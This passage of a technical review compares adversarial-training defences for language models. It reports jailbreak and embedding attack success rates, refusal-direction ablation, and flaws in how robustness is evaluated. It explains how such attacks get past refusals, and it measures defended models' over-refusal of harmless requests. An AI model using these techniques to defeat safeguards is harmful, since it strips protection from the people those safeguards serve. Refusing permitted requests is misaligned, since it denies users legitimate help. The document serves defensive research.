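| Llama-3-8B | 27.1 / 11.8 / 13.3% | 29.9 / 16.1 / 11.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5 / 19.9 / 16.6% | 69.7 / 45.7 / 21.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4 / 14.9 / 11.6% | 38.4 / 14.8 / 8.75% |

The two methods perform similarly against adversarial suffixes, but ReFAT is better against rewritten requests, especially on Mistral. One would expect this if both kinds of attack suppress the refusal direction. ReFAT trains the model on that shared effect, so how much an attack rewords the original request matters less.

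The comparison is somewhat biased towards ReFAT, though, because Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's settings on 40 AdvBench requests but used the default settings for CAT and R2D2, after finding that small changes often damaged those models. ReFAT's advantage also depends on the attack. On Mistral, AutoDAN succeeded 28.5% of the time against ReFAT, slightly more than the 27.4% against R2D2.

Some of the remaining harmful answers counted as successful attacks have little to do with the attacks. Without an attack, the ReFAT version of Llama 3 answered 7.6% of the requests in a way judged harmful, and PAIR raised that rate by only about four percentage points. The released LAT model's rate rose from 3.25% without an attack to 20.7% under PAIR. ReFAT's advantage over LAT against PAIR is therefore larger than the gap between their final rates.

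In Yu and colleagues' experiment, plain refusal training barely changed GCG's attack success rate on Llama 3, which was 27.1% before training and 28.3% after. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, it removed most of GCG's success. This could be because Sheshadri and colleagues also penalise the harmful answer, while Yu and colleagues only reward the refusal, but the data and judges differ too.

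In one of ReFAT's failures outside standard English, the Llama 3 version apologised in Italian before writing code to attack a web application. In another, it explained a server vulnerability in slang, calling the user "bro". These individual examples don't give a failure rate for each language or show how the model treats a harmful request written in Italian from the start. MULBERE, a multilingual extension of targeted LAT, addresses this kind of gap.

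### Perturbing rewritten requests

To address the weakness to rewriting, MixAT first rewrites the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as adding a sympathetic backstory, and then runs CAT's ten-step search around the embeddings of the new text. By default, it does this in half of the batches and uses the plain request in the others. The budget is still only 0.075, but the model now trains on small perturbations around many points far from the original request.

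Dékány and colleagues argue that reporting each attack's success rate separately makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try several methods. They therefore count a request as broken if a direct request or any of six attacks obtains a harmful answer. Against the released LAT version of Llama 3, no single attack succeeded on more than 25% of the requests, but together they succeeded on 40%.

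| Model | Original | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 82.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% |

The abstract reports figures below 20% for MixAT and above 50% for earlier defences. This oversimplifies the results, because MixAT's figures on Llama 3 and Mistral and the released LAT model's 40% don't fit those ranges. But MixAT beat CAT by a wide margin on all six models.

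On Zephyr, combining rewritten requests with embedding perturbations in training left fewer requests breakable than using either alone. Training on rewritten requests without perturbations left 77.5% breakable, mostly through suffixes and jailbreaks written by people. Perturbations without rewriting, on the same short training schedule, left 75%. Alternating between the two left 15% to 72.5%, depending on the proportions. Applying the perturbations to the rewritten requests left 5% to 22.5%, with no clear best proportion.

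MixAT protects best against attacks that resemble its training. PAIR and a related method, TAP, also rewrite requests with a language model, and on Llama 3 each succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Training on rewritten requests did not produce robustness to suffixes, however. GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% against CAT, which is robust to suffixes but not to rewriting. Dékány and colleagues reduced GCG's success rate against MixAT to 2.5% by adding GCG suffixes to 10% of the training examples, but training then took almost eight times as long.

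Individual rates can be far off because the tests used only 40 requests and the attacks involve chance. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same CAT version of Zephyr, and it broke 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. The share of requests broken by at least one attack varied from 40% to 70%. MixAT's results changed much less between runs. In a test on 240 requests that left out GCG and the human-written jailbreaks, the remaining attacks broke 56.2% of requests for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT, so the small sample does not explain the difference between them.

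Three other test conditions can make a model look safer than it is:

- **Precision.** Xhonneux and colleagues and Dékány and colleagues trained their models with weights rounded to 4 bits, which saves memory. A CAT version of Zephyr that Dékány and colleagues trained and ran without rounding was breakable on 90% of requests instead of 67.5%.
- **Repeated sampling.** When the software picks tokens with more randomness, the average ASR on the MixAT version of Llama 3 hardly changes, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten tries goes up.
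- **Borrowed prompts.** TAP prompts written for the original Zephyr worked on 7.5% of requests against the CAT version, compared with 27.5% for prompts written for that version.

### The cost in refusals and usefulness

A model that refuses everything would pass all these tests, so the results mean little without a measure of how useful the model still is. The usual multiple-choice benchmarks, such as MMLU, can miss excessive refusal because they normally omit the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Chat software always adds the template, and tests of harmful requests normally include it. A model can therefore refuse heavily in conversation and still score well on MMLU.

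Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU without the chat template, slightly above the ordinary Zephyr model's 60.3%, even though it refused more than half of their harmless requests. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, Mistral and Phi-3 trained with CAT refused 20 each, and the original models refused none. Dékány and colleagues found that adding the template lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8% but left CAT's almost unchanged.

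The loss is easier to see on open-ended questions. CAT lowered scores on MT-Bench, which has a maximum of 10, from 6.74 to 5.81 for Mistral and from 5.76 to 4.64 for Gemma. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a smaller loss from LAT on Llama 3, whose MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3% and whose MT-Bench score fell by about 1%.

Over-refusal shows up most on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Dékány and colleagues found that the six original models answered 94 to 99% of its 250 requests, while the CAT versions answered 42 to 73% and the MixAT versions 40 to 74%. MixAT's figure also varied between training runs, with three runs on Zephyr giving 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%. MixAT's MMLU scores stay close to the originals', so a comparison based on MMLU would not show most of the over-refusal.

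Yu and colleagues report almost no over-refusal on XSTest. Llama 3 complied with 97.6% of requests after ReFAT and 96.6% after CAT, compared with 97.2% for the original model. One reason may be that the 150 risky-sounding requests in the training data also came from XSTest, though the test used 100 others. If so, a small number of examples can prevent much of the over-refusal, at least on requests of the same type.

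That can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues gave the released LAT model no such training, and it still had a compliance rate of 98.0% in their test. Dékány and colleagues measured 63.6% for the same model by checking whether it refused, whereas Yu and colleagues used judges trained to assess the safety of an answer. The low over-refusal reported for ReFAT therefore needs to be checked by counting refusals directly.

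The type of harmless request matters too. Dékány and colleagues tested the released LAT model on Xhonneux and colleagues' 40 harmless requests, and it answered all of them. Most of these requests, such as one for a cake recipe, contain nothing that sounds dangerous.

Developers can trade some robustness for usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven CAPO versions of Gemma, which ranged from a robust model with no measurable ability to one less robust than the original. They associate larger training budgets with more robustness and less usefulness in the main text, but describe the opposite in the appendix. Dékány and colleagues instead scaled the weight changes after training. On Zephyr, applying between half and all of MixAT's change kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while applying more than the full change made the model refuse too much.

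LAT did not offer a good compromise between robustness and usefulness on Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues trained the model with each of LAT's two losses for preserving ability. With the KL penalty, it answered 93.2% of the XSTest requests, but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. With the ordinary fine-tuning loss, attacks succeeded on 52.5%, but the model answered only 38.4% of the XSTest requests and its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, no better than guessing among four options.

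## Tests with larger perturbations of the embeddings

A tester who sets the embeddings directly can raise the perturbation budget gradually and see where a model stops refusing. Adversarial prompts don't allow this, because they can only move an embedding to the position of another token. The obvious experiment is to attack one trained model, with its weights fixed, at its training budget, then at twice that budget, five times and higher multiples. Most published experiments instead vary the training budget or don't limit the size of the attacker's perturbations.

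### Varying the training budget

Xhonneux and colleagues plotted results for CAPO versions of Gemma trained with four budgets between 0.0125 and 0.1. They measured each version's MMLU accuracy and its GCG loss, which is high when the harmful answer remains unlikely under a GCG attack.

The GCG loss ranged from near 0 to about 14.9, and the upper value corresponds to a probability of roughly 3 in 10 million. As the loss rose, MMLU accuracy fell from about 39%, the original model's score, to 0. Guessing would give 25%, so a model that scores 0 must have stopped giving usable answers, and this is the only reason it is hard to jailbreak.

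In the main text, the most robust and least accurate model is the one trained with the largest budget, but in the appendix it is the one trained with the smallest. The main text is probably right, because training Gemma without any perturbations barely changed its MMLU score or its robustness to GCG, and a very small budget should have a similar effect. However, the CAPO version of Gemma in the paper's main results had a budget of 0.1 and scored 37.5% on MMLU. If the main text is right, the model that scored 0 must have differed in some other setting too, so it is unclear how much the larger budget alone reduced accuracy.

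Fu and Wang tested seven training radii on Vicuna and Qwen2.5-7B, using the suffix attacks GCG and BEAST. On Qwen, CAT's results were very sensitive to the radius, and ER-CAT was more robust in most cases with a radius above 0.02. Small differences between radii may be noise, because GCG's attack success rate on Vicuna ranged from 12% to 30% when Fu and Wang varied only the regularisation coefficient.

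The number and length of the search steps also limit the perturbation. Fu and Wang's search takes ten steps of length 0.01 for each token, so it can move an embedding by at most 0.1. Raising the radius above 0.1 would have had no effect without more or longer steps.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) removed the radius from training and limited only the number of steps, mainly so that there was one less setting to tune. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt for a given answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer, kept the 16 that worked best and ran CAT on them. DAT was substantially more robust than earlier methods. Its advantage over the CAT baseline cannot come from larger perturbations, because that baseline was also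 trained without a radius, and probably comes from the more varied prompts.

Without a limit on the perturbation's radius, the model learns to withstand a short search for a perturbation that breaks it. An unlimited perturbation can break any model, so the true worst case is as bad after training as before. The training loss can fall only because the search stops long before it finds that worst case. A stronger attack would therefore be a search with more steps. Hu and colleagues list only prompt attacks for their evaluation, and these cannot show how well such a model withstands a longer search.

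### The correlation between embedding attacks and GCG

Xhonneux and colleagues suggested that continuous embedding attacks could replace GCG in robustness tests and use less compute, because a model's losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99. If the correlation held generally, a test with larger embedding perturbations might also help predict how robust a model is to adversarial text.

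The p-value shows that the correlation rests on only four models. For $n$ models with a correlation of $r$, the usual test computes

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks up the probability of a value at least this extreme. With $n=4$, this probability simplifies to exactly $1-r$. A p-value of 0.0075 therefore gives $r=0.9925$, which rounds to the reported 0.99. Five models with a correlation of 0.99 would have given a p-value of about 0.001, and seven would have given about 0.00002. Four is also the number of budgets in the paper's plot.

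With four models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to almost 1. One model with extreme losses can also produce a high correlation. For example, if the GCG losses were 1, 2, 3 and 15 and the embedding losses were 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 10, the two attacks would rank the first three models in opposite orders, but the correlation would still be 0.98.

Something like this may have happened here, because one version of Gemma in these experiments scored 0 on MMLU. A model that no longer produces sensible text gives a low probability to any particular harmful answer, whether the attacker changes the embeddings or the prompt. The two losses would then rise together even if resistance to one attack did not improve resistance to the other. A better test would compare models that are equally useful but differ in robustness, including models trained by other methods.

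It is also unclear whether all four models faced embedding attacks of the same size. The paper describes the embedding loss as a measure of robustness during training, when each model has its own limit on perturbation size. If the plotted losses come from those attacks, the largest perturbations were eight times as long as the smallest.

### Attacking the embeddings of trained models

The closest thing to a direct test is in an appendix, where Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the embeddings of Phi-3 and Gemma in two ways. They first kept the perturbations within each model's training budget but ran the search for 100 steps, compared with ten in training. The versions trained with CAT and CAPO gave the harmful answers lower probability than the original models did, even though the original models faced a budget of only 0.05, no larger than that of any trained version. The protection within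 the training budget therefore does not depend on the attacker's search being as short as the one used in training.

In the other experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues removed the budget and ran the attack for 200 steps. The loss fell almost to zero for the CAT and CAPO versions of both models, well below the level at which the models gave an affirmative response to every harmful request. They present this as a sanity check for gradient obfuscation, in which a defence seems robust only because it makes the gradients useless to the attack. If CAT and CAPO had obfuscated the gradients, the unlimited attack would probably have failed too, so its success is evidence that the gradients still worked.

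These experiments test perturbations within the training budget and perturbations of unlimited size, but nothing in between. The models might fail just above the training budget or stay robust up to ten times that budget. Their margin may protect them against perturbations somewhat larger than those used in training, but nobody has measured how much larger.

Researchers could use the unlimited attack to narrow this range by recording how far it had moved the embeddings when the model first complied. For example, if a model trained with a budget of 0.1 complied when no embedding had moved by more than 0.3, three times the training budget would be enough to break it. A smaller perturbation might also work, because the attack does not minimize the perturbation.

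In later work on CAT, Fu and Wang used only prompts as attacks, and so did *MIXAT*. Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak tests of LAT also used only prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN with direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. None of these papers reports a test at a finite budget above the training value, though one may exist elsewhere.

### The re-evaluation of circuit breaking

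Circuit breaking shows how misleading a weak embedding attack can be. This defence trains a model to redirect the activations that lead to harmful text, so that a harmful answer breaks down as the model writes it. Unlike CAT and LAT, it does not search for adversarial perturbations during training.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious of the low success rates that its developers had reported for embedding attacks with no budget, because unlimited continuous attacks on other kinds of models normally succeed every time. They repeated the test on the two models that the developers had released, using the original code and judge with a few changes to the attack:

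| ASR of the embedding attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better search at the same cost | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better search, with 20 outputs checked per request | 100% | 100% |

About half of the increase came from a better search, which Schwinn and Geisler had not even tuned. The rest came from checking more outputs, which makes a large difference even if each output is fairly unlikely to be harmful. If each had an independent 10% chance, for example, the chance of at least one harmful output in 20 would be

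$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

The outputs came from successive stages of one attack, so they were not really independent. But counting any harmful output is reasonable for a model with published weights, because an attacker can generate as many answers as they like and keep the best.

The judge does not seem to have inflated the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random outputs and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, although other outputs for the same request were harmful. Of 20 outputs that the judge had marked as safe, three were harmful.

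The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breaking, including Llama-2-7B-chat. The result therefore shows that circuit breaking does not stop an unlimited attacker, but not whether circuit breaking makes an attack harder. Comparing the models at several finite budgets, or by the number of steps each withstands, could reveal a difference.

Testers of CAT and LAT should check the attack before trusting a low ASR. If a model seems to withstand perturbations five times its training budget, they should run the same search without a budget. If that also fails, the search is probably too weak to support a claim of robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues' attack passed this check.

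Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, recommend a similar approach. They note that researchers eventually broke more than 50 defences published in earlier work on adversarial robustness, in areas such as image recognition. They expect fewer independent re-evaluations of language models, because these models cost much more to run and attack.

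Removing the budget is a less useful check for text attacks. Schwinn and colleagues note that text attacks without any limit often fail unless people put considerable effort into them. A text attack may therefore fail because the search was poor, and it is hard to tell whether it was. This is a practical reason to test with embedding attacks even when the main concern is text attacks.

### Forced text and elicited content

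Success with an unlimited budget can also be misleading, because the attacker may have forced the model to repeat text the attacker chose. For example, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 produce a sentence from a 2025 news article. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so the information must have come from the embeddings. Fort (2023) showed in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* that an attacker who controls the activations of a few tokens can dictate the exact text that follows.

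By a rough count, a single embedding in Llama-3-8B can hold almost 200 times as many bits as it takes to specify a string of 20 tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify and the string takes about 340. The embedding has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The model can't translate all of these bits into text, so the real capacity is smaller, but an attacker usually controls more than one embedding.

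Forced text adds little to the harm an attacker can do. An attacker who targets a complete set of dangerous instructions must already have them. If the attacker targets only an opening such as "Sure, here is a guide", the model writes the rest, which helps the attacker only if it contains accurate instructions rather than a refusal or nonsense.

The loss in Xhonneux and colleagues' unlimited attack measures only how likely the target text is. A low loss shows that the attacker can override the refusal, but not that the model then gives useful help. Schwinn and Geisler's result is stronger evidence of harmful content because a judge assessed the generated answers. But a judge that can recognise harmful text may be unable to determine whether the instructions would work or whether they go beyond the search's target.

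A test can separate the two by asking for information that the attacker does not have. Suppose a developer trains a model to know an eight-digit key and keep it secret. The attacker may search for a perturbation that makes the model write "The key is", but does not know the digits. If the model then writes the right key, the digits must have come from the model, since a random guess would be right only once in 100 million attempts. Searching for a perturbation that produces the digits themselves would not show that the model knew the key, because such a search could make a model write digits it had never seen.

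That second model, a copy that never learned the key, is also a useful control, because the tester can run the same attack on it and compare the results. For harmful requests, the control could be a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. If the judge scores its answers as highly as the full model's, the score does not measure how much real help the attacker got. Using one perturbation for many requests also reduces the problem, because the perturbation has less room to encode a separate answer to each.

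Forcing is less of a concern with small budgets, but there is no cutoff below which it disappears. Testers who raise the budget should therefore record both how likely the target text becomes and what the model writes after it. A single ASR would not show, for example, that a model begins to comply at three times its training budget but gives accurate information only at five times, or that its answers turn into nonsense before they become useful.

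### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to break robustness into smaller problems that they can measure reliably. A typical jailbreak test needs a varied set of harmful requests, an attack that optimises a proxy for harm, and another language model to judge the answers. Changing any of these can alter the ASR, as the tests with different judges showed for LAT. If the judge is a commercial model, its owner may also update it between studies.

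They propose simpler tasks, such as getting a model to use a particular slur, which software can detect without a judge. Another option is to measure how far an attack raises the probability of a fixed response, which may be harmless. They also suggest testing models that reveal a key only when they receive a secret trigger. Because the trigger exists, the tester knows that a successful attack is possible, so a failure must be due to the search.

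The probability of a fixed response changes smoothly as the perturbation budget grows, so even a small experiment could show where a model begins to fail. Measuring this probability also takes little compute, which would allow several training runs at each budget.

But an attack can raise the probability of an agreeable opening by forcing that text. The probability is therefore a poor measure of harm, though it is a good measure of how well a search works or how much effort it takes to overcome a refusal. The hidden key avoids this problem as long as the search never targets the key.

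Schwinn and colleagues also discuss objections to their proposal, mainly that simplified tests may lead researchers to solve the wrong problem. In image recognition, models that withstood small bounded perturbations sometimes failed when someone changed the colours or added a sticker. Similarly, putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely can be enough to get a language model to answer. A model could withstand perturbations of up to ten times its training budget around every request in the test and still comply with a polite version that lies farther than that from all of them.

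The objection is strongest for a hosted service, where a test with larger embedding perturbations can reveal a weak refusal but cannot replace tests with rewritten requests. When the weights are published, the embedding test is much closer to the real threat. Its main limitation in that case is that an attacker can also change the activations at later layers, which a limit on the size of embedding perturbations does not restrict.

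## Tests at other layers and along the refusal direction

Researchers in image recognition found years ago that training on perturbed inputs does not reliably protect a network's later layers. Most tests on language models remove the refusal direction, and the results depend heavily on how the attacker chooses that direction.

### Hidden layers of image classifiers

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, attacked the intermediate layers of classifiers trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. They ran each image through the first layers as usual, then used PGD to perturb the activations that entered the rest of the network. They based each layer's perturbation limit on how much adversarial images typically changed the activations there.

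The classifiers were less accurate under these attacks than under attacks on the image itself. Accuracy generally fell with the depth of the attacked layer and recovered somewhat in the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues also estimated how sensitive the networks were near the test images. Adversarial training had made the whole network less sensitive, but it had no consistent effect on the sensitivity of the later layers taken alone.

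Matching the budgets does not make the two attacks equally strong, because PGD inside the network can use the same budget in any direction. As in the two-layer example, the early layers may keep changes to the image from affecting fragile later layers.

This fragility gave little help to an attacker who could change only the image. Kumari and colleagues searched for a damaging change to the activations and then for an image that reproduced it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was 47.46% accurate under this attack and 47.41% accurate under ordinary ten-step PGD. The new attack was slightly stronger on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 90.78%, compared with 92.52% under PGD.

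Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier with perturbations at both the input and one hidden layer, an early form of LAT. Its accuracy under attacks on the image reached 53.8%, compared with 47.1% after the same amount of further training on perturbed images alone. Random noise at the hidden layer brought no improvement, so the gain depended on searching for damaging perturbations.

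*Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) uses a network's hidden layers to guide an attack on its input image. The method, LAFEAT, freezes the network and trains a small classifier on the activations of each layer. It then searches for a change to the image that fools both the network and one of these classifiers. LAFEAT reduced one defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 77.7% to 0.2%.

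However, most of that drop did not require using the hidden layers. AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that does not use them, had already reduced the same defence to 1.4% accuracy. On a network with ordinary adversarial training, adding the hidden classifier to LAFEAT lowered accuracy only from 41.21% to 41.05%. The main benefit was that the search often needed far fewer steps.

In both studies, the attacker had to find an image that produced the damaging activations. An attacker with a language model's weights can set the activations directly, so fragile inner layers matter much more in that case.

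### Removing the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues, who developed ReFAT, compared several defences under refusal ablation. The table gives the ASR when the attack resets the value along the refusal direction to the harmless average, with the same requests and judges as in their prompt tests:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3% | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | 70.0% | 44.2% |
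| R2D2 | 43.9% | 44.6% | not tested |
| CAT | 36.5% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| LAT | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

CAT's robustness to text attacks did not carry over to ablation. On Gemma, GCG succeeded on 14.9% of requests against CAT and 54.7% against plain refusal training, but under ablation CAT did 20 percentage points worse than refusal training. LAT did not help much either, even though it trains on perturbations of the residual stream at several depths. Ablation raised the LAT model's rate of harmful answers by more than 40 percentage points.

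ReFAT has by far the lowest rates, but ablation is the attack it trains against. The test differs from the training only in details, such as the prompts used to compute the direction. ReFAT's score therefore measures how well it resists the attack it was trained on, and is little evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack. Even against ablation, the training only partly worked on two of the models. Ablation raised the rate of harmful answers by less than three percentage points on Llama 3, but from 5.8% to 21.1% on Mistral and from 5.2% to 18.8% on Gemma.

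When asked for an algorithm to crack passwords, the original Llama 3 under ablation began with "A challenging task!" and went on to describe methods. The ReFAT version under ablation also opened with a chatty remark, but then declined and explained why. Ablation still affected the tone of its opening, but that opening no longer led to a harmful answer.

Other groups have not reproduced ReFAT's results. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably obtain the reported numbers. Brugere and colleagues trained ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B with three random seeds and then removed the difference in means. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.80 and the ReFAT version 0.73. They were testing their own rival defence, and their version of ReFAT may not match the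 original. Still, the large benefit in the table above comes from the developers' own experiments.

### Directions borrowed from another model

An attacker can also compute the refusal direction on one model and remove it from another. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* with three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained on perturbed embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They used Casper and colleagues' code to train the last two.

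For each version they took the refusal direction at layer 14, computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. They then removed a direction at all layers and positions while the model answered 520 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that each model still refused, so higher is safer:

| Source of the direction | Original | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
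| The model under attack | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The original model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| The LAT model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

When each model was attacked along its own refusal direction, the one trained in embedding space was clearly the most robust. Abbas and colleagues also conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable than the original, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence intervals are 16.9 to 23.9% for the original and 13.7 to 20.1% for LAT, and the gap between the rates is only about 1.4 standard errors. The intervals also reflect only the choice of requests, and another training run might give a different result.

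The ranking changes in the other rows. The model with embedding-space training refused only 13.7% of requests when the LAT model's direction was removed, compared with 38.1% when its own was removed. Its own activations therefore gave a poor estimate of the direction, but its refusals still depended on something close to the direction in the other models. An attacker could train a LAT version of such a model, which takes little compute, and remove that version's direction from the original model.

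Under the most damaging direction tested on each model, LAT had the highest refusal rate at 16.9%, followed by embedding-space training at 13.7% and the original model at 10.8%. LAT's lead over the original is statistically clear, but its lead over embedding-space training is not. Each model responded to more than 80% of the requests without refusing, so none would be safe to rely on. These refusal rates cannot be converted into an ASR, because an answer that does not refuse may still be useless.

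Abbas and colleagues repeated the attack with directions taken from and applied at other layers. The attack still worked best at layer 14 on all three models, so LAT had not moved refusal to a different depth. At layers 2 to 4, removing the direction made the LAT model give an unusually large number of invalid answers. LAT's perturbations at layer 4 might explain the invalid answers at that layer, but not at layers 2 and 3.

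### Concentrated or distributed refusal

To find out why the LAT model's direction was so effective, Abbas and colleagues applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the activation differences between paired harmful and harmless instructions. If each difference is a row of a matrix, SVD finds a set of perpendicular directions and a singular value $s_k$ for each. The share of the differences along direction $k$ is

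$$\frac{s_k^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}.$$

For example, the differences $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$ have singular values of 4 and 2, so the shares are 80% and 20%. If all differences pointed the same way, the first direction would have a share of 100%.

| | Original | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 49.4% | 43.8% | 54% |
| Second direction | 4.8% | 4.8% | 20% |
| Both together | 54.2% | 48.6% | 74% |

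The paper concludes that LAT makes refusal more concentrated, while an earlier online summary by the same researchers describes it as more distributed across several components. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Refusal is more concentrated in the sense that two directions account for more of the differences in the LAT model than in the others. But the second direction is more than a third as large as the first in the LAT model, compared with about a tenth in the original model, so the LAT model also makes more use of a second dimension.

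The shares alone cannot show which description matters for robustness. Harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and wording, and the second direction might reflect those differences without influencing refusal. If it did cause refusals on its own, the LAT model should have kept refusing more often after the attack. Removing both directions and counting the refusals would show which description matters.

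*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank of the activation differences and make ablation less effective. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is 1 if all differences lie along a single line. The shares above give a stable rank of about 2.0 for the original Llama 2, 2.3 after embedding-space training and 1.9 after LAT.

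The refusal rates follow the same order when each model is attacked with its own refusal direction. Three versions of one model are too few to establish a link, however, and the results with directions taken from other versions suggest that a higher stable rank may only make the refusal direction harder to estimate from a model's activations, without making the model less dependent on it. Tests of training with varied refusals should therefore include directions from other versions of the same model.

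### Directions found by gradient search

The difference in means is a simple estimate, and an attacker can look for a better direction with gradients. Coalson and Hong used both the difference in means and refusal direction optimisation (RDO), the gradient search that Wollschläger and colleagues developed. They removed each direction in turn and gave the models 200 harmful requests. The baseline called augmented refusal training uses no adversary, but includes examples in which the model refuses after a harmful beginning. The first number in each cell is the ASR with the difference in means, the second with RDO:

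| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 / 63.5% | 92.0 / 93.0% | 91.0 / 93.0% | 60.0 / 44.0% |
| Augmented refusal training | 1.0 / 6.5% | 2.0 / 16.0% | 1.5 / 4.5% | 42.5 / 22.5% |
| CAT | 0 / 3.5% | 0 / 13.5% | 0.5 / 1.0% | 0 / 25.0% |
| LAT | 7.0 / 3.0% | 51.5 / 23.5% | 56.5 / 37.0% | 0 / 0.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0 / 2.5% | 16.0 / 37.5% | 0 / 22.0% | 9.0 / 6.5% |

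Coalson and Hong's result for LAT on Llama 3 agrees fairly well with Yu and colleagues' 45.0%. Both groups probably tested the same model, since Coalson and Hong used official releases where available. LAT's protection varies between models, from almost complete on Gemma-2-9B to less than half on Gemma-2-2B.

The two groups got different results for CAT on Llama 3. Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 36.5%, while Coalson and Hong measured 0% with the difference in means. The trained models must differ, because a weak attack cannot explain the 0%. The same attack broke the original model on 92% of requests, far more than Yu and colleagues' version did. Coalson and Hong's CAT model complied with only 18% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 98% for the original. Yu and colleagues reported 96.6% for their CAT model, although their judges probably missed some refusals.

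If a model refuses almost everything that sounds dangerous, an attack has to weaken its tendency to refuse further before it starts to comply. The same applies to LAT on Llama 2, which had a low ASR but complied with only 10% of the XSTest requests. Over-refusal probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because CAT also resisted the difference in means on both Gemma models, which still complied with 64% and 72% of those requests.

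RDO's gradient search exposed weaknesses that the difference in means had missed, raising CAT's ASR from 0 to 25% on Gemma-2-9B and DeepRefusal's from 0 to 22% on Gemma-2-2B. DeepRefusal trains with the difference in means removed, so the model had learned to withstand that estimate of the refusal direction better than RDO's. Against LAT, however, RDO usually did worse than the difference in means, so it evidently had not found the most damaging direction. An attacker would try both and keep the better one.

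A model can also resist prompt attacks but remain vulnerable to ablation. The LAT version of Llama 3 had an average ASR of 2.0% across six prompt attacks, but ablation broke it on half of the requests. Gemma-2-9B with augmented refusal training was vulnerable to both ablation and FlipAttack, a prompt that reverses the order of the words and asks the model to restore it. FlipAttack succeeded on 82% of requests. When Coalson and Hong restored the refusal direction during the attack, the ASR fell to 0, while a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

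### Several directions at once

The independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found all worked better than random directions, but each additional one tended to be less effective. This may be because the growing number of constraints made the search harder, or because a model has only a few independent ways to refuse. They tested ordinary chat models that had not been trained against latent attacks.

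Coalson and Hong turned the search for further directions into a defence. In each of ten rounds, RDO finds a new refusal direction and adds it to a list, and the model then trains to refuse with every direction on the list removed. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the removal is

$$h'=h-QQ^\top h.$$

With one direction this is ordinary ablation. With two directions along the first two axes, it would turn $(5,5,3)$ into $(0,0,3)$.

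On Llama 3, removing all ten directions raised the ASR only from 0 to 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a control version that removed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still rely on the earlier ones. Removing all ten of its directions raised the ASR to 97%. ReFAT likewise removes only the current direction at each layer, so an attack on several directions might defeat it too. This is an inference, since ReFAT finds its directions differently.

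The 1% was again measured against the directions used in training. A single direction from RDO, presumably fitted to the finished model, reached 17%. The last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts, so removing them may have changed little. Despite its redundant refusal directions, the model continued with harmful text on more than 80% of requests when the attacker wrote the first few words of a compliant answer.

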